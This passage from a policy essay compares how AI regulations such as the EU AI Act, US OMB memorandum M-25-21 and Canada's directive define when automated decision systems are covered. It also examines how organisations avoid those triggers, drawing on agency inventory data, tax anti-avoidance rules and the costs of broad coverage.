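| Absolute bars, such as one on profiling | Calling a scoring tool preparatory | Having AI extract facts for a simple rule to judge |
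| Judging linked systems together | Splitting a process into small modules | Splitting it among firms that never see the whole |
| Recording and registering exemptions | Silent self-classification | Saying that no exemption is needed |
| Burden of proof on whoever claims the exemption | Relying on the other side's lack of evidence | Producing convincing paperwork |
| Power to reclassify | Relying on a convenient self-assessment | Staying unnoticed |
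| Duties that rise in steps | Escaping everything at one threshold | Scoring just below a step |
| Basic notice for every system | Keeping the software secret | A notice too general to use |

### Purpose, stakes and influence

If a law covers software based on its purpose, an employer can't avoid the law by having a person approve the results with 1,000 clicks, because the software still ranks job applicants. Employers' tools may therefore be high-risk under the EU AI Act even if a person makes the final decision, according to *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026).

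Nobody has yet observed whether the AI Act's purpose trigger prevents avoidance, because the duties attached to it have been postponed to December 2027 (European Parliament, 2026). Until then, the case for the trigger rests on argument, and its weak point is that the provider describes the purpose.

The Commission's draft guidelines make insincere disclaimers of high-risk uses less useful. According to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a provider has to exclude those uses "clearly, concretely and coherently" in all its materials. This requirement also costs honest companies money, since the maker of a general text tool has to check every brochure and code sample for an example that ranks job candidates.

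A trigger based on stakes needs no list of uses and excludes trivial decisions, but organisations can dispute whether an effect is significant, as Uber did over its temporary blocks. M-25-21 combines a stakes-based definition with a list. It names 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including pre-employment screening, but an agency can rebut the presumption by showing that a particular use does not meet the definition.

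The words "assists or replaces" in Canada's directive are harder to avoid than most triggers, because they cover a hiring score however closely the recruiter reviews it. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, favours a similar test for US agencies. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, she says that it "can be really hard to tell" whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it is part of the process. That is true of a hiring score, but less true of software that only arranges a file for an official, which is how Canada's immigration department describes Chinook.

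### What US agencies did with a narrower test

American agencies are a rare case in which the effects of narrowing a trigger can be observed. In 2024, they had to flag AI that affected rights or safety if it would "control or significantly influence" outcomes. In April 2025, M-25-21 replaced that wording with the "principal basis" test.

The Brookings report *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses of AI that appeared in the inventories for both 2024 and 2025. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 received the high-impact label in 2025 and 32 did not. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Nine were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and the 32 included machine learning that triages threats at FBI field offices. Another eight uses gained the label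 for the first time.

The narrower test therefore coincided with a loss of about 15% of the matched uses that had carried a flag. This is a real effect, but much smaller than the loophole that critics of New York's rule feared would "swallow the law". The figure is uncertain because many uses had no identifier for tracking them from year to year.

Agencies also reported 110 uses that fell into the presumed categories but that they determined were not high-impact. They labelled 445 of 3,611 uses high-impact, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tabulation of OMB's data. If all 445 came from the presumed categories, agencies exempted 110 of 555, or about 20%, and the share is higher if some came from outside those categories. The 110 excludes uses that an agency never recognised as belonging to a presumed category.

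Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, told FedScoop that many agencies justified these exemptions by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. She called the definition "extremely narrow". How much it covers may depend on whether a decision can have more than one principal basis. M-25-21 refers to "a principal basis", so a hiring score can qualify even if an interview matters just as much. Brookings describes the test as "the principal basis", which suggests that there can be only one. Agencies that read it this way would exempt more systems than the text allows, much as German courts narrowed the SCHUFA test by asking whether a score was the exclusive reason for a refusal.

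Agencies had until April 2026 to bring high-impact uses into line with the safeguards or stop using them. Around the deadline, several agencies changed their inventories and some removed high-impact labels, according to FedScoop. The timing is also suspicious, though an agency might make these changes either to escape the safeguards or because it had finally checked its entries properly.

Agencies also classify their systems very differently. The Department of Veterans Affairs labelled 215 of its 367 uses high-impact, or 59%, while the Department of Health and Human Services labelled 2 of 447. Their different work explains part of the gap, because Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and the health department does a great deal of research and administration. But Brookings counts 89 uses at the health department that support health and medical services, and at most two of them are labelled high-impact.

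These counts do not prove avoidance, since the memorandum allows agencies to rebut the presumption and some of the 110 exemptions must be correct. To find out how many are correct, researchers would have to compare the agencies' reasons with what officials do with the output.

### Criteria for the reviewer

Criteria can exclude the bare click while still rewarding careful review. The US government's personnel office, OPM, has published an unusually specific set for federal hiring. Its director, Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, tells agencies to ask what in fact supplied the justification for a decision. A tool that screens résumés is typically not a principal basis if an official:

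- reviews the whole application, and not only the AI's summary of it;
- justifies the result by referring to the application; and
- would reach the same result from the original documents.

If officials merely ratify the output, the use is high-impact "notwithstanding the nominal review step". The same applies if an official gives written reasons that only restate the software's, without checking them against the application.

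This lets an inspector check the file for a reason that the official took from the application. California's definition instead depends on whether the reviewer "analysed" the output, and that analysis may leave no record. But written reasons are becoming weaker evidence, because a language model can produce 1,000 plausible ones, each citing a line from the right résumé, faster than a recruiter can read ten applications.

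Meeting these criteria uses up the time that the software was supposed to save. At five minutes per application, reviewing all 1,000 takes 83 hours. Agencies may look for a shortcut in Kupor's separate advice on scores, which allows an official to check how the software derived a score "in summary form". The same passage requires a review of the whole application, so the shortcut should not work, but an agency with thousands of applicants has a reason to emphasise the summary.

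Kupor wants agencies to use more AI in hiring, and his memorandum includes a model form with a box for "not high-impact". The official completing the form has to describe the facts of the workflow, which should discourage empty claims. But the form makes it quicker to write standard phrases as well as honest documentation. The memorandum's advice also does not bind agencies in the way that M-25-21 does.

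Criteria also have limits. Uber's written protocols did not protect it in the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment would probably have met any of these criteria, but the discriminatory AI still affected whom they chose.

### Absolute bars and linked systems

The EU AI Act does not allow systems that profile people to use the Article 6(3) exemption. An authority therefore only has to examine what the software does, without assessing the human reviewer or how much the system influences the decision. The hiring tool profiles the 1,000 people it evaluates, so it cannot use the exemption, however minor its role.

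The drawback is that a bar treats helpful and harmful profiling alike. Software that checks whether recruiters apply the same standard to every candidate could protect applicants, but if it evaluates the recruiters, it is subject to all the high-risk duties, and its provider may decide not to offer it in Europe. Both the drawback and the benefit are theoretical for now, because the bar has not yet applied to anyone.

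The EU and the US take opposite approaches to splitting. The European Commission wants authorities to judge linked AI systems together, whereas M-25-21 covers only the functions that use AI, "rather than the entirety of an information system". According to a footnote in M-25-21 that Kupor quotes, agencies may build AI into a high-impact decision process without the AI itself being high-impact.

Suppose a federal agency uses AI to extract each applicant's skills, then ranks applicants with a points formula written by its staff. The memorandum's definition of AI excludes software that follows only human-written rules, so it doesn't cover the formula. Because the AI only extracts skills, the agency can argue that it is not a principal basis for any decision. The European approach might not cover this process either, just as it might not cover the spreadsheet that rejects everyone with less than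 five years' experience.

Judging systems together also has a drawback: the supplier of a harmless module may have to produce documentation because of what another company's module does, possibly without knowing that the other module exists. The SCHUFA judgment is the best evidence that courts can assess two companies' roles together, but it concerned a single score and a bank that relied on it in almost every case.

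### Exemptions on the record

Requiring organisations to put exemption claims in writing stops them from silently deciding that a law does not apply. These requirements differ mainly in how much the public learns.

| Rules | What the organisation must do to claim an exemption | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's law | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Write an assessment and register the system | The condition it relies on, but no reasons |
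| M-25-21 | Notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing | A summary of the determination and its justification |

A public record lets anyone count the exemptions. The American inventory lists 110, but Cornell's researchers could not tell how many New York employers had exempted themselves.

Such a record would take little time to produce. If an official needed half a working day to document each exemption, all 110 would take about 440 hours across the federal government. But it would not identify an organisation that claims to be outside the law altogether.

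Even organisations that accept their duties may leave the forms blank, and a register that agencies can leave mostly empty puts little pressure on them. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about risk. AI Analytics found that agencies reported an established way to appeal for only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses. A blank entry does not mean the agency skipped the work, and many of the 445 were not yet in use.

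Somebody also needs the power to reject a claim that a system falls outside the rules. Under M-25-21, an agency's chief AI officer can reverse any determination at any time, but the same officer has to promote the agency's use of AI and so has a reason not to examine claims closely. National authorities under the EU AI Act will be independent of the companies they supervise, but they will need time and staff to find doubtful claims. The results depend heavily on that effort. In New York, the state's auditors found far more possible violations than the city's department had.

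### Rules and standards

The choice between a precise trigger and a general one is an old problem in legal theory. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis, distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, from standards, whose content a court or regulator settles afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive carefully is a standard. Rules usually cost more to write. Standards cost more to interpret and apply, because people have to predict what a court will decide and the court has to work out what the standard requires.

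In automated decision-making, "meaningful human involvement" is a standard. A matching rule might require a reviewer to open the file for at least two minutes and record a reason. Suppose, using invented figures, that the rule costs €1 million to research and draft and the standard costs €100,000. If each employer then pays €200 for legal advice under the rule and €1,100 under the standard, the rule is cheaper overall once the law covers more than 1,000 employers. Hiring laws often cover many thousands of employers, which favours rules.

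Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it requires. This helps employers who want to comply, but McBarnet's work on company accounts suggests that it also helps those who want to avoid the law. An employer that wants to avoid a two-minute rule knows it only has to leave each file open on the screen for two minutes. Under the standard, the same employer has to worry about how a court will judge its records.

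Kaplow treats a law's level of detail as a separate question from whether its content is set before or after people act, so a rule set in advance can still be simple. A rule covering "any software that scores job applicants" defines in advance what is covered and contains no threshold that an employer could arrange to stay below. But it covers too much, including a tool that awards a point for having a driving licence. Legislators who want a trigger that is both certain and hard to avoid may have to accept some of this excess coverage.

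### General anti-avoidance rules in tax law

Tax authorities have dealt with avoidance for longer, and many countries have adopted a general anti-avoidance rule. This rule lets them deny the tax benefit of a transaction that follows the letter of the law but has no substantial purpose except to save tax. A law on automated decisions could similarly bar organisations from relying on any arrangement whose main purpose is to escape the law's duties.

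The 1,000 clicks would clearly fail this test, since they serve no other purpose. A recruiter who reads every application would pass. The AI that feeds a simple formula would be harder to judge, because an employer may reasonably prefer a formula that applicants can understand.

There is evidence that general anti-avoidance rules reduce tax avoidance. *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule* (Cowx and Kerr, 2024) used a difference-in-differences design to compare changes in avoidance among firms in countries that introduced or strengthened such a rule with changes among firms elsewhere over the same period. Avoidance fell significantly among both domestic and multinational firms, and most among firms that had previously avoided the most tax. *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance* (Leung, Richardson and Taylor, 2019) studied 517 Chinese firms from 2006 to 2010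 and also found less avoidance after China introduced its rule in 2008. This evidence is weaker because China made other changes to its corporate tax on the same day.

Cowx and Kerr found the strongest effect in countries where the taxpayer bears the burden of proof. The burden of proof also mattered in the cases on Article 22, probably more than the article's wording. Uber lost in the case of three drivers because it could not show what its employees had contributed, while SCHUFA did better in courts that required claimants to prove how a bank had used its score.

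Placing the burden of proof on the organisation disadvantages an employer that reviews applications carefully but keeps poor records. However, keeping better records takes only modest extra work. A recruiter who has already read 1,000 applications can write a short reason for each in about eight hours, at 30 seconds per application.

A general anti-avoidance rule may deter firms from avoiding tax mainly because it adds to an existing system of audits. If so, it would achieve less under laws on automated decisions, where audits are rare. Firms send their tax authority a return every year, so an inspector can at least see a suspiciously low tax bill. An employer that decides a law on automated decisions doesn't cover it usually sends the regulator nothing.

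Such rules can also create costs. Koch, Rehrl and Spengel (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, reviewed the EU's measures against corporate tax avoidance since 2015, of which general anti-avoidance rules are only a part. They accept that individual measures reduced profit shifting, but conclude that the extra revenue appears limited compared with the added complexity, compliance costs and harm to investment. They recommend removing measures that no longer justify their cost. European companies already subject to both Article 22 and the AI Act could make a similar complaint.

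Koch and colleagues also show how easily researchers can overestimate avoidance. One study put America's annual revenue losses from profit shifting at $77–111 billion. When later researchers removed double-counted profits, the estimate fell to about $11 billion. Estimates of how many employers avoid a hiring law deserve even more caution, because they rest on website searches and a few dozen email replies, while tax researchers work with detailed company accounts.

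The most serious objection to a "main purpose" test is that it makes it harder for an organisation to find out in advance whether its process is lawful. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down the country's first general rule against tax avoidance in 2004, about a year after it took effect, because its wording was too vague. Tax authorities in some countries reduce this uncertainty by giving advance rulings on planned transactions. A data protection regulator could offer the same service, but only if it had the staff.

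### Steps and basic notices

Legislators can also make avoidance less rewarding by increasing duties in steps. If full duties cost €300,000 a year and begin at a single threshold, an organisation that gets below it saves the whole amount. With a 5% chance of detection, the fine has to exceed €6 million to make avoidance unprofitable. If the duties rise in four equal steps instead, moving down one step saves €75,000, and a fine of more than €1.5 million is enough.

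However, steps create more boundaries to argue about, and an organisation may still claim to be several steps lower than it is. Evidence on French firms with 49 employees shows that people respond to such boundaries, partly by misreporting. The four levels in Canada's directive may have a similar effect, although the immigration department's seven Level II scores are too few to show it.

The lowest step could be a short notice for every system that affects a decision about a person, regardless of how much a human is involved. An employer would gain little by avoiding a duty it can meet with one sentence in an email. The notice would also help applicants use their other rights, since those who do not know about the software have no reason to ask what the recruiter did. Australia comes closest to this, but its duty is not yet in force and an entry in a privacy policy will satisfy it.

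A notice does not by itself change any decision. If every rejection letter mentions software, applicants may stop reading the notice, and they will not learn from it whether an employer let the score decide or barely looked at it.

### The case against broad triggers

Most of the drafting choices that close the clerk's route also bring more software under the law, and the objections to this are strong. The first concerns trivial tools. Officials increasingly have a general-purpose AI assistant on their computers. According to a senior OMB official quoted by FedScoop, more than three quarters of the large US agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. An official who asks the chatbot to summarise a benefit claim is using AI to assist judgment, but may then use it to correct the spelling in a letter. A law that covers every tool that "assists" would apply to the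 first task and not the second, and nobody could complete a separate assessment for each use.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) narrowed a broad reporting duty because individual reports on every use of off-the-shelf commercial AI would be "impracticable". Agencies only have to certify that such uses exist, although they must still report each high-impact use separately. Breadth therefore proved burdensome in practice, even for a government that was listing only its own software.

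Broad triggers may also overwhelm regulators. Suppose a province's employers and lenders register 10,000 systems and the regulator spends 20 hours checking each one. At 1,700 working hours a year, this would take about 118 people, while Quebec's regulator has 92 authorised posts for all its work. Checking a random 2% would take fewer than three people but would miss most of the false claims. The few dangerous systems would also be harder to spot among thousands of harmless ones.

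Defenders of broad triggers can answer that narrow ones have not produced thorough compliance either. American agencies had only 445 high-impact uses to document, and they still left out much of the required information. That suggests the problem was a lack of enforcement more than too many systems. But it also gives reason to doubt that agencies would have done better with several times as many.

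Both kinds of trigger can be unclear. A small employer may not know whether its software "assists" a decision, and it will find it at least as hard to tell whether a score is "a principal basis" or whether a review is "meaningful". A broad purpose trigger is often the clearest of these for the employer, but it covers more tools.

The most difficult objection to a broad trigger, such as one based on purpose, is that an organisation owes the same duties even if people carefully review its decisions. The lender from the earlier example could pay €300,000 a year to comply or €200,000 for proper review. Under a trigger based on the degree of automation, the lender would choose proper review if adequate enforcement made it too risky to confirm the software's decisions with a click, and a person would read all 20,000 applications. Under a purpose trigger, the lender owes the €300,000 either way.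 Proper review would bring its total to €500,000, so it has a reason to let the software decide alone. Applicants would gain an explanation and a right to contest the result, but nobody would read their applications beforehand, when a reader might have caught a mistake.

This objection assumes that the regulator catches nominal sign-offs. If it doesn't, under the first trigger the lender pays about €4,400 for sign-offs without any real review, and applicants get neither a person who reads their file nor an explanation. A broad trigger is therefore easiest to defend where enforcement is weak, although a weak regulator will also struggle to enforce the duties that the trigger imposes.

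A law could try to keep both benefits by covering every scoring tool but reducing the duties of organisations that prove their reviewers catch mistakes, for example by testing them with planted errors. The lender would choose proper review only if the reduction were worth more than the €200,000 that the review costs, which is two thirds of the value of the duties. A reduction that large would give lenders a new reason to fake their reviews, so someone other than the lender would have to run the test.
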